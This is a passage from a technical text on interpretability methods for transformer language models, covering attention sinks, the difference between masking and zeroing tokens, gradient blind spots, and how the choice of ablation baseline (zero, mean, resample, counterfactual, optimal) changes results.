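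Zeroing the value of token $j$ turns the output into $o-s_jv_j$. Masking its key also takes $e^{a_j}$ out of the softmax denominator, so every other weight grows to $s_k/(1-s_j)$, and the output becomes

$$o_{\text{masked}}=\sum_{k\neq j}\frac{s_k}{1-s_j}\,v_k=\frac{o-s_jv_j}{1-s_j}.$$

If the token's value is already zero, zeroing it changes nothing, but masking its key multiplies the rest of the head's output by $1/(1-s_j)$.

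Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 and values of 0, 5 and 0. The output is 0.06 × 5 = 0.3. Masking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the output becomes 3.0, ten times as large. The third token also has a value of zero, but masking it raises the output only to about 0.31, because it frees just 4% of the weight.

The final normalization rescales the whole residual stream, which usually leaves the ranking of the predicted tokens unchanged. Masking rescales one head's output and leaves the other components at that layer unchanged. This changes how much the head contributes relative to the rest of the model, so it can change the top prediction.

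Subtracting the original output from the masked one gives

$$o_{\text{masked}}-o=\frac{s_j}{1-s_j}\,(o-v_j).$$

A token can look inert under one intervention and influential under the other, because masking it has no effect when its value vector $v_j$ equals $o$, the head's weighted average, whereas zeroing $v_j$ has no effect when $v_j$ is already zero.

### Attention sinks

Attention weights as high as 0.9 on a single token are common in trained language models. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that, beyond the first two layers, the heads of Llama-2-7B attend heavily to the first token even when it is irrelevant to the prediction. They named such tokens attention sinks.

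A program running a language model on endless text can save memory by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but the models tested got much worse once the first few tokens had dropped out of this cache. With the 1,024 most recent tokens in the cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that guessed evenly among 100 tokens would have a perplexity of 100.) With the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, its perplexity was 5.40.

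The damage varied widely between models. The perplexities below come from 400,000 tokens of books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | No initial tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

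Dropping a token from the cache masks its key in every head. Xiao and colleagues attribute the resulting collapse to the missing part of the softmax denominator. They also showed that the content of the first tokens hardly matters, since Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5.60 with four line breaks in their place. But the line breaks supplied value vectors as well as keys, so this test does not separate the effect of the denominator from the effect of what the tokens write.

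In GPT-2 small, the attention sink depends on position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that tokens in the second half of a 40-token text gave 56% of their attention to the first position, averaged over all heads outside the first three layers and the last one. The figure stayed at 56% when they set the first token's embedding to zero but kept the vector that encodes its position. It fell to 1.7% when they instead gave the first token the second position's vector.

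The MLP in the first layer helps draw attention to the first position by turning the position vector into a signal that the keys of later layers pick up. Those keys match a learned bias in the queries. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped this signal between the first two positions, attention to the first position fell to 3.5%. The MLP's output at the first position has no direct path to the logits at a later position, but it helps set the size of what dozens of heads write at that later position. Direct logit attribution would therefore miss an influence that runs through most of the model.

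Deleting the first token from the prompt differs from masking its key, because deletion moves the next token into first place. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that removing the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models put before the text, weakened the sink only in the shallowest layers.

### What the sink is for

The simplest account is that a head uses the sink to switch itself off. Softmax weights have to sum to one, even when none of the tokens is useful to the head. If the sink's value is close to zero, the masking formula can be rearranged to show what the sink does to the other tokens:

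$$o\approx(1-s_{\text{sink}})\sum_{k\neq\text{sink}}\tilde s_k v_k,\qquad \tilde s_k=\frac{s_k}{1-s_{\text{sink}}}.$$

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* that $1-s_{\text{sink}}$ acts as a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that each head computes separately at each position. Masking the sink fixes the gate at 1, fully open.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe if that was the previous token, and to the beginning-of-sequence token otherwise. Among the tokens the paper plots, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token the shortest. The head therefore makes a large change to the residual stream when the previous token is an apostrophe, and almost no change otherwise.

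Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax head sometimes needs an attention sink to output nothing. In the task he studied, a model must output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a marked trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A single softmax attention layer that solves the task accurately enough must put nearly all its weight on the first token, the sink, at every position without a trigger. If it put much weight on ordinary tokens instead, their values would have to be near zero to keep the output near zero, and the layer could not average those tokens at the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions. ReLU attention can give every token a weight of zero, so it solves the task without a sink. Because the task is synthetic, the proof shows that a sink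 can be necessary, but not what sinks do in trained language models.

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks serve a broader purpose by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer mixes this information, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the prompt lacked the beginning-of-sequence token. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, and the Llama 3.1 family fits this prediction. The share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average is 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

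Another of their experiments reveals a weakness in the word-change test. They trained small models (about 120 million parameters) with the beginning-of-sequence token always in first place, then ran them without it. The sink disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed first token formed a sink at whatever token came first, and adding the beginning-of-sequence token barely changed their loss (2.69 with it, 2.70 without). If Gemma 7B depends on the token as the first group of models did, some of the extra spread could come from the model no longer working properly, rather than from faster mixing.

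Testing whether a sink acts only through the denominator requires keeping its key and removing its value. Fu and colleagues did this in two Qwen3 models by zeroing the first token's value, either in every head or only in heads that gave this token more than 75% of their attention. They then ran nine benchmarks.

| | Unchanged | Zeroed in strong-sink heads | Zeroed in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
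| Qwen3-8B, average score | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.42 | 75.46 | 50.27 |
| Qwen3-14B, average score | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.05 | 79.05 | 74.67 |

In the strong-sink heads, the first token's value carries nothing that these benchmarks need, so the token must act through its attention weight. Fu and colleagues also call the drop from zeroing the value in all heads "negligible", which is hard to reconcile with the smaller model's loss of 25 points on MMLU. The first token evidently writes something useful in heads where the sink is weaker.

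A short value vector is also weak evidence that a token is inert, because the head multiplies that vector by a large attention weight. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that a head with all its weight on one token outputs zero only if that token's value vector is exactly zero. The value vectors of real sinks only approach zero. In a 124-million-parameter model trained for *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), the value vectors at the first position were on average 42% as long as those at later positions.

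Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* that a token's small value can affect the behavior of a transformer that controls a robot. The beginning-of-sequence token looked like a typical sink because it received a lot of attention and had a small value, but zeroing that value raised the robot's success rate by 13 percentage points in one run and 6 in another. The first and last action tokens, which earlier work had also called sinks, had values of ordinary length, and masking or zeroing them changed the success rate by less than 4 points. Neither the attention a token received nor the length of its value reliably indicated its effect.

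### Learned sinks and gates

Some newer models have a sink built in. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models add one learned number $b$ per head to the softmax denominator:

$$s_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{e^{b}+\sum_m e^{a_m}} .$$

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this design. The extra term has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the head's output and only shrinks the weights of the real tokens. Deleting it divides the head's output by the share of the attention weight that the real tokens had.

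The extra term also changes which upstream components are inert. In ordinary attention, a component that raises all of a head's scores by the same amount has no effect, because the increase cancels in the softmax. *Heads of Security* (2026) notes that the increase no longer cancels if it leaves out the sink. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0 and the sink has $b=0$. Each token gets a third of the weight. Raising both scores by 1 increases their combined share from 67% to 84% and the head's output by about a quarter. Without the built-in sink, each token would have half the weight before and after.

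If sinks only absorbed unused attention, a built-in sink should replace the first token in that role, but the evidence is mixed. In the small models of *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, the sink moved from the first token to the built-in term in every variant that had one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in a test, a learned sink took over in some heads, while in others the first token kept much of its attention. The designers saw no consistent gain in perplexity and left the learned sink out. Fu and colleagues note that the first token can still attract a lot of attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has a learned sink.

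Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with a 1 added to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to a permanent token with a zero key and a zero value. When they dropped the real initial tokens from the cache, the model's perplexity rose to 29,214, far worse than the 27.87 of an ordinary model trained the same way.

One explanation is that the first token's value also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which a bare number cannot do. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that GPT-OSS still appears to use its beginning-of-sequence token as a sink, and suggests that the model needs the token for this reason. The damage from zeroing the first token's value in all heads of Qwen3-8B would fit this explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

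A more drastic change is to give each head an explicit gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by multiplying the heads' outputs by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. They trained several variants of a 15-billion-parameter model and measured the average attention on the first token.

| Type of gate | Attention on the first token |
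|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On each head's output, separately for every dimension | 4.8% |
| On each head's output, one number per head | 7.3% |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On each token's value, before the weighted average | 29.7% |
| On the output, but the same for every input | 36.4% |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The attention sink almost vanishes only when each head can shut off its own output in response to the current token. A gate that cannot close leaves the sink nearly intact, and a gate on the values, which depends on the attended token instead of the current one, removes only part of it. I think this is the best evidence that large sinks serve mainly to shut heads off, because they nearly disappear when a gate can do that instead. This may not hold for every gate, since the gated models in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that had no extra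 softmax term kept their sinks.

These designs make a large difference to the effect of an ablation. If a head gives the first token 46.7% of its attention and the token's value is zero, masking the token multiplies the head's output by 1.88. At 4.8%, the factor is 1.05.

### When an influential score looks inert

Masking can also hide a token's influence. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Masking either of the first two tokens shifts nearly all the weight to the other, so the output stays 1. Masking both gives the third token all the weight, and the output falls to 0. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* and call the effect attention self-repair.

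This is the case $v_j=o$ from the masking formula. Zeroing the first token's value without changing the weights does lower the output, to 0.5. So when two tokens have the same value, zeroing reveals an influence that masking misses, which is the reverse of what happens with a sink.

Gradients miss the influence too. Let $z$ be an output logit and $g_k=\partial z/\partial s_k$ the rate at which $z$ would change if the weight on token $k$ changed by itself. Raising the score $a_j$ raises $s_j$ and lowers all the other weights:

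$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j}=s_j(1-s_j),\qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j}=-s_ks_j\quad(k\neq j).$$

The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=g_js_j(1-s_j)-\sum_{k\neq j}g_ks_ks_j .$$

Because the weights sum to one, $1-s_j$ equals $\sum_{k\neq j}s_k$. Substituting this in the first term,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

Each term describes a transfer of weight from token $k$ to token $j$. The transfer is small if token $k$ has little weight, and it does not change $z$ if the two tokens are equally useful. In the example, the first two tokens have the same $g$ and the third has almost no weight, so the gradient is close to zero for both scores that produce the output.

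Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output. They counted a case when at least two tokens had more than 1% of the weight and the values of $g$ for all such tokens were nearly equal. Every input contained some, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds, which Edin and colleagues chose only to get a manageable set of examples. Ablations of these cases gave stronger evidence, since removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

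The components at risk of seeming inert are those whose output feeds into a head's keys and queries. For example, a prompt might mention Mary twice, and a head might divide its attention between the two mentions and copy the name. Removing a component that draws the head's attention to the first mention would seem to do nothing, since the head would copy "Mary" from the second. That result is correct if the question is what happens when this component alone fails. Edin and colleagues' gradient method, GIM, instead estimates the joint effect of the interacting attention scores. They acknowledge that this is the right target only when a change would affect several of those scores.

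Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe another way these gradients can vanish. When one token has nearly all the weight, every other $s_k$ in the formula is tiny, so the gradient is tiny too. A large change to a key or query could still move the weight to other tokens and have a big effect that the gradient does not predict. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly after the change and use gradients only for the rest of the model, which recovered many important keys and queries in Pythia-12B that the plain gradient had missed. This method would not help with self-repair. In the example with equal values, the recomputed weights go from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 1, 0), but the first two tokens have the same $g$, so the estimated effect is still zero.

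### The softmax over the vocabulary

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output softmax's probabilities, but changing the gaps between logits does. A component can therefore make the right answer less likely without changing that answer's logit. If the right answer has a logit of 2 and the two alternatives have logits of 0, the right answer's probability is $e^2/(e^2+2)\approx0.79$. If a component then raises one alternative's logit to 2, that probability falls to $e^2/(2e^2+1)\approx0.47$.

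| Measure | Without the component | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's logit | 2 | 2 |
| Logit difference from the raised rival | 2 | 0 |
| Logit difference from the other rival | 2 | 2 |
| Answer's probability | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Loss | 0.24 | 0.76 |

A component that adds 2 to another token's logit and nothing to the answer's looks inert if one checks only the answer's row of the direct logit attribution. Centring the logits does not solve this, because in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, raising one logit by 2 raises the average by only 0.00004.

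The loss for a correct answer $t$ shows why its own logit is not enough:

$$-\log p_t=\log\sum_v e^{\ell_v}-\ell_t .$$

The first term contains every logit in the vocabulary.

The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels. The log-probability difference that Kramár and colleagues list among the common measures is therefore the same as the logit difference. This measure covers only two tokens. In the indirect object task, a component that strongly raised the logit of "the" would not change the difference between "Mary" and "John", even if the model stopped answering with a name. A component that raised the logits of both names equally would not change it either.

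The answer's probability, $p_t$, depends on every rival's logit as well as its own. Its sensitivity to the answer's own logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is close to zero when $p_t$ is near 0 or 1. For example, if the answer has a logit of 10 and its two rivals have logits of 0, removing a component that contributes 3 to the answer's logit lowers $p_t$ only from 0.9999 to 0.998. Log-probability has a sensitivity of $1-p_t$, which is close to zero only when $p_t$ is near 1, so it still responds to changes in an unlikely answer's logit.

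Probabilities and log-probabilities can create interactions between components that are independent at the level of logits. Suppose the answer has a logit of 2, and two components each raise a different rival's logit from 0 to 6. The answer's probability is 0.009. Removing either component raises it only to 0.018, because the other rival still dominates, but removing both raises it to 0.79. In log-probability, removing either component alone adds about 0.7, while removing both adds about 4.5. With the normalization scale held fixed, the components' effects on the logits add up, so removing the first component raises the logit difference between the answer and the first rival by 6 whether or not the second component is present. An interaction that appears in probabilities but not in any logit difference comes from the output softmax alone.

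## What should take the removed component's place?

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else. Most of the examples so far have used zero, but there are other options, and the choice can determine whether the component looks essential or irrelevant.

Let $c(x)$ be the component's output on the current prompt $x$, and let $x'$ be another prompt drawn at random from the same collection. Five baselines are common.

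| Baseline | Value written instead of $c(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What changes if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[c(x')]$ | What changes if it always writes its average output? |
| Resample | $c(x')$ | What changes if it responds to an unrelated prompt? |
| Counterfactual | $c(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched prompt | What depends on the detail in which the two prompts differ? |
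| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant with the lowest expected loss | How well can the rest of the model do without any information from the component? |

The optimal constant comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, who define it as

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(\ell(x\mid\mathrm{do}(C=a)),\ \ell(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. Measuring the loss against the correct answers instead generally gives a different constant.

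Counterfactual ablation pairs every prompt with a partner prompt. In the indirect object task, the partner is usually the same sentence with three different names, so that no name repeats. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its mean over such prompts. The choice of partner determines what the experiment measures. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that if the partner swaps one name for a random one, the task becomes distinguishing the right name from a random one. For broader behaviors, suitable partners may be hard or impossible to construct.

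### One component, several answers

In the two-dimensional example, the rest of the model writes $(3,0)$, the component writes $(0,4)$, and the logit gap between tokens $A$ and $B$ is 1.70. Suppose now that the component writes 0, 4 or 8 in the second coordinate with equal chance, depending on the prompt, and that it writes 4 on this one. If it writes $c$, the gap is

$$\ell_A-\ell_B=\frac{6\sqrt2}{\sqrt{9+c^2}} .$$

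| Baseline | Value written | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.83 | +1.13 |
| Mean | 4 | 1.70 | 0 |
| Resample | 0, 4 or 8 | 2.83, 1.70 or 0.99 | +0.14 on average |
| Optimal, if $A$ is right 90% of the time | 2.4 | 2.20 | +0.50 |

Zero ablation repeats the earlier comparison. The change of 1.13 is the full effect of the component's presence on this prompt, including the effect of any output it would produce regardless of the prompt.

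Mean ablation has no effect on this prompt because the component's output here happens to equal its average. On a prompt where the component writes 0, the same ablation would lower the gap by 1.13, and on a prompt where it writes 8, it would raise the gap by 0.70. A mean-ablation effect of zero on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing. Averaging over prompts helps only if we average the absolute changes, since increases and decreases would otherwise partly cancel.

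Positive and negative changes also partly cancel in resampling. The figure of 0.14 is the average of +1.13, 0 and −0.70, whose average absolute value is 0.61. The resampled values average 4, as in mean ablation, but the result differs because the gap does not depend linearly on what the component writes. Counterfactual ablation would give one of these three changes, depending on the partner.

The optimal constant in the table minimizes the loss against the correct answers, assuming that $A$ is right 90% of the time whatever the component writes. The loss is lowest when the model gives $A$ a probability of 0.9, which requires a gap of $\ln 9\approx2.20$ and hence $c\approx2.4$. With this constant, which the component never writes, the ablated model has a lower average loss than the intact one (0.325 against 0.364). The constant that best matches the intact model's own predictions, as in Li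 and Janson's definition, is about 4.2, close to the mean. The +0.50 in the table therefore comes partly from correcting the model's confidence and only partly from losing the component.

### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt the model's performance. It deletes what the component had computed about the current prompt, which is the effect most experimenters want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing.

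An S-inhibition head in the indirect object circuit shows the difference. Its output helps steer the name movers away from the repeated name. If an experimenter replaces that output with the head's output from a prompt where the other name repeats, the replacement may steer the name movers away from the right answer. The model could then do worse than it would with no signal, and the ablation would overstate how much the head's information helps.

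Spoofing can also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. The inserted value may contradict what other components have computed from the prompt, and the later layers were not trained to handle such contradictions. This is the main objection to ablation as a method. If the model fails on inputs unlike those in training, we may learn little from the failure about what the component does on normal ones.

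None of the baselines avoids the problem entirely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. But the mean can also be a value that never occurs, as when a component that writes either 0 or 8 has a mean of 4. Resampling uses a value the component has written on some input, though perhaps never alongside the rest of the current stream. Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual ablation, and cite the argument that components then take only values they would naturally produce. Because the original and counterfactual prompts share most of their words, the replacement also conflicts less with its surroundings. But it still carries information about everything the two prompts have in common, so the better it fits the current prompt, the less information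 it removes.

The choice of replacement can reverse a result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a small circuit can perform a task, and tests each circuit by cutting the other connections with counterfactual ablation. With mean ablation instead, two of the circuits for completing Python documentation fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while a third, in Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 0.92. A circuit that works under one kind of ablation may therefore fail under another.

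In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed peak ablation, an early attempt to find a less harmful constant. It replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value, which they find by sorting activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one. They use "neurons" to mean the individual numbers in a head's weighted average of values. They ablated a random half of these neurons and measured how often the model's top prediction was right.

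| | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampled from random text | 26–30% | 18–27% |

The differences between the three constants are small because most of these neurons center on zero. In a vision transformer, there was no clear difference, and in RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons ablated, zero did better than the peak. Resampling did badly partly because the replacements came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than drawing them from similar prompts.

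### Fitting the constant

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component. In their method, optimal ablation, they replace the component with a constant, which carries no information about the prompt, and choose the constant that gives the lowest loss.

The argument that this is the right choice takes a few lines. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the component always writes $a$. Zero and mean ablation each use a single $a$. Resampling draws $a$ at random, independently of the current prompt, so its expected loss is an average of $g(a)$ over the draws. An average cannot be lower than the minimum:

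$$\mathbb{E}_a[g(a)]\ \ge\ \min_a g(a)=g(a^*) .$$

The optimal constant therefore does at least as well as zero, the mean or a resampled value, and it also removes all the information the component carried about the prompt. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss under those baselines must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant avoids that loss without providing any information about the prompt. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, since its replacement value depends on the prompt.

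The inequality holds, but its interpretation is open to question. A constant fitted to a task can push the model toward answers that are common in that task or correct its confidence, as it did in the two-dimensional example. A small loss under optimal ablation shows that a constant can replace the component on this set of prompts, but the component may still be needed on a wider set.

No formula gives $a^*$ for a real model, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent. They compared the baselines for every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task.

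| Baseline | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this baseline (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation raises the loss about nine times as much as optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the best constant. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, most of the increase under zero ablation comes from the zero itself. The choice of replacement also changes how components rank. Optimal ablation's ranking agrees best with that of counterfactual ablation, which is reassuring because the two methods limit spoofing in different ways.

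They then looked for circuits by keeping a small set of connections between components and ablating the rest. They measured loss as KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

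The comparison with circuits worked out by hand is more informative because it does more than compare one baseline's loss with another's. Under the older baselines, an automatic search found circuits for the indirect object task that were smaller than the manual one and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the manual one by only 29%. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since the manual circuit came from a close study of the mechanism and presumably contains the parts that matter.

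The factual recall experiment changes the baseline in causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues (2022). To find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, causal tracing adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", restores one component's original output, and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. But the noise leaves traces of the original words. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise, and to 8.7% when Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant.

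The constant showed a sharper contrast between layers than noise did. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest figure for any group of five attention layers with noise was 20.2%. For groups centered on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The peak is higher with the constant partly because Li and Janson fitted each constant to maximize the recovery from restoring the component. That fitting would also raise the figures for the middle layers, so their low recovery is more convincing evidence that they do little for this task.

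Li and Janson also point out that applying the unembedding to the residual stream partway through a model, a common way to read its intermediate predictions, gives the same result as setting all later layers to zero. They tried a gentler version that replaces only the later attention outputs at the last token with fitted constants and keeps the MLPs running. In GPT-2 XL, the resulting predictions were within a loss of 0.01 of the model's final ones from about layer 35. The tuned lens, a learned linear map that serves the same purpose, did not get that close even at the last layer.

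### What later work made of optimal ablation

Mueller and colleagues used three baselines with attribution patching, which they applied to single connections to find circuits. In three of the tests below, the score measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. The last test uses a small model trained to contain a known circuit, and its score is higher when the method identifies the true connections more reliably.

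| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual ablation does best wherever the score depends on the circuit's behavior. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected, because they also used counterfactual ablation to measure that behavior. The two constants do slightly better where the true circuit is known. Li and Janson fit the constants together with the circuit, so that each constant suits the connections that remain. Mueller and colleagues found that this required too much computation, so they computed the constants beforehand. Their result shows that precomputed optimal constants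 have little advantage over means, but they did not test the full procedure on the larger models.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a more serious limitation when they tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its right answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. When optimal constants replaced everything outside the manual circuit, the circuit gave the right name on practically every prompt the model had answered correctly. But it repeated only 10.0% of the model's errors, compared with 15.2% under mean ablation and 40.6% under resampling. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit with optimal constants corrected the other 90% of the errors.

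The constants had been fitted to the model's full output distribution, including its errors, but errors occur on less than 1% of the prompts and so hardly affect an average loss. In a separate test with mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored 63 of the head outputs omitted from the circuit, each at a particular position. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Those outputs determine many of the model's errors, even though they look dispensable in an average over all prompts.

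The pattern does not hold for the manual circuit that completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model, where optimal constants reproduced 42.5% of errors, compared with 38.9% for resampling and 35.8% for the mean. Resampling also has a drawback that is not reflected in the error figures. In this circuit, agreement on correct answers was 47.2% under resampling, compared with 77.1% under mean ablation.

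### Massive activations

Zero and the mean differ most for a few enormous numbers in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that up to four entries of LLaMA2-7B's stream are thousands of times larger than the median. These entries are in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and the first period or line break. An entry counts as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

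These are single entries of the stream, not whole component outputs, but the same baselines apply. Sun and colleagues overwrote them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run. Replacing them with zeros raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their average values gave a perplexity of 5.47 and an accuracy of 68.94%. Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero did no harm.

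Mean ablation removes only what varies with the input, which is the only part that can carry information about the prompt. Zero ablation also removes the average. Since removing the variation does no harm, the collapse under zero ablation must come from losing the average. The entries vary little. The largest has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. Later layers depend on these entries being present, much as they depend on a bias term, but the exact values carry almost no information.

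The constant affects the model through the two couplings described earlier. At a token with massive activations, these few entries determine almost all of the normalization scale. After dividing by that scale, the token's vector is nearly the same on every prompt, and its keys attract attention from later tokens. Sun and colleagues found that attention in LLaMA2-7B concentrates on these tokens in the layers after the massive activations appear. Setting the entries to zero therefore disrupts the attention sinks that many heads use.

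Another experiment supports this reading. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, which gave the model an explicit constant to attend to, and it did not develop massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues found that this remedy does not work for every architecture. They also repeated the ablations on many more models, this time with the beginning-of-sequence token in place. The figures are perplexities on Wikipedia text.

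| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the entries to their means is harmless in every row, so the entries carry little information in any of these models. The models differ greatly in whether they need the constant. Sun and colleagues called massive activations indispensable, which holds for LLaMA and Mistral but not for Phi-4 or OPT. Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable sign that distinguishes the two kinds of model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) suggests that too constant a value may even hurt performance. It traces massive activations to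 a single layer, after which the token's vector hardly varies between prompts, and reports that reducing this consistency improved performance on several tasks.

These experiments also show that anyone using "the mean" as a replacement needs to specify which positions it covers. Owen and colleagues averaged first tokens and later tokens separately because their values differ so much. Averaging over all 4,096 positions of a sequence would instead shrink a value of 2,557 at one or two positions to about 1. Replacing the first token's value with that average would probably do as much damage as replacing it with zero.

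### Swapping against zeroing

Massive activations are a constant with hardly any signal. Most components write a mixture of constant and signal, and *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) tries to measure how much of each by ablating every component twice. In the paper's terms, "content" is the part that depends on the prompt, and "substrate" is the part that the computation needs regardless of the prompt.

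One motivating example is the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", which GPT-2 small completes with "Yahoo". Replacing the output of the first MLP layer at the last token with its output on the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer from first place to 95th.

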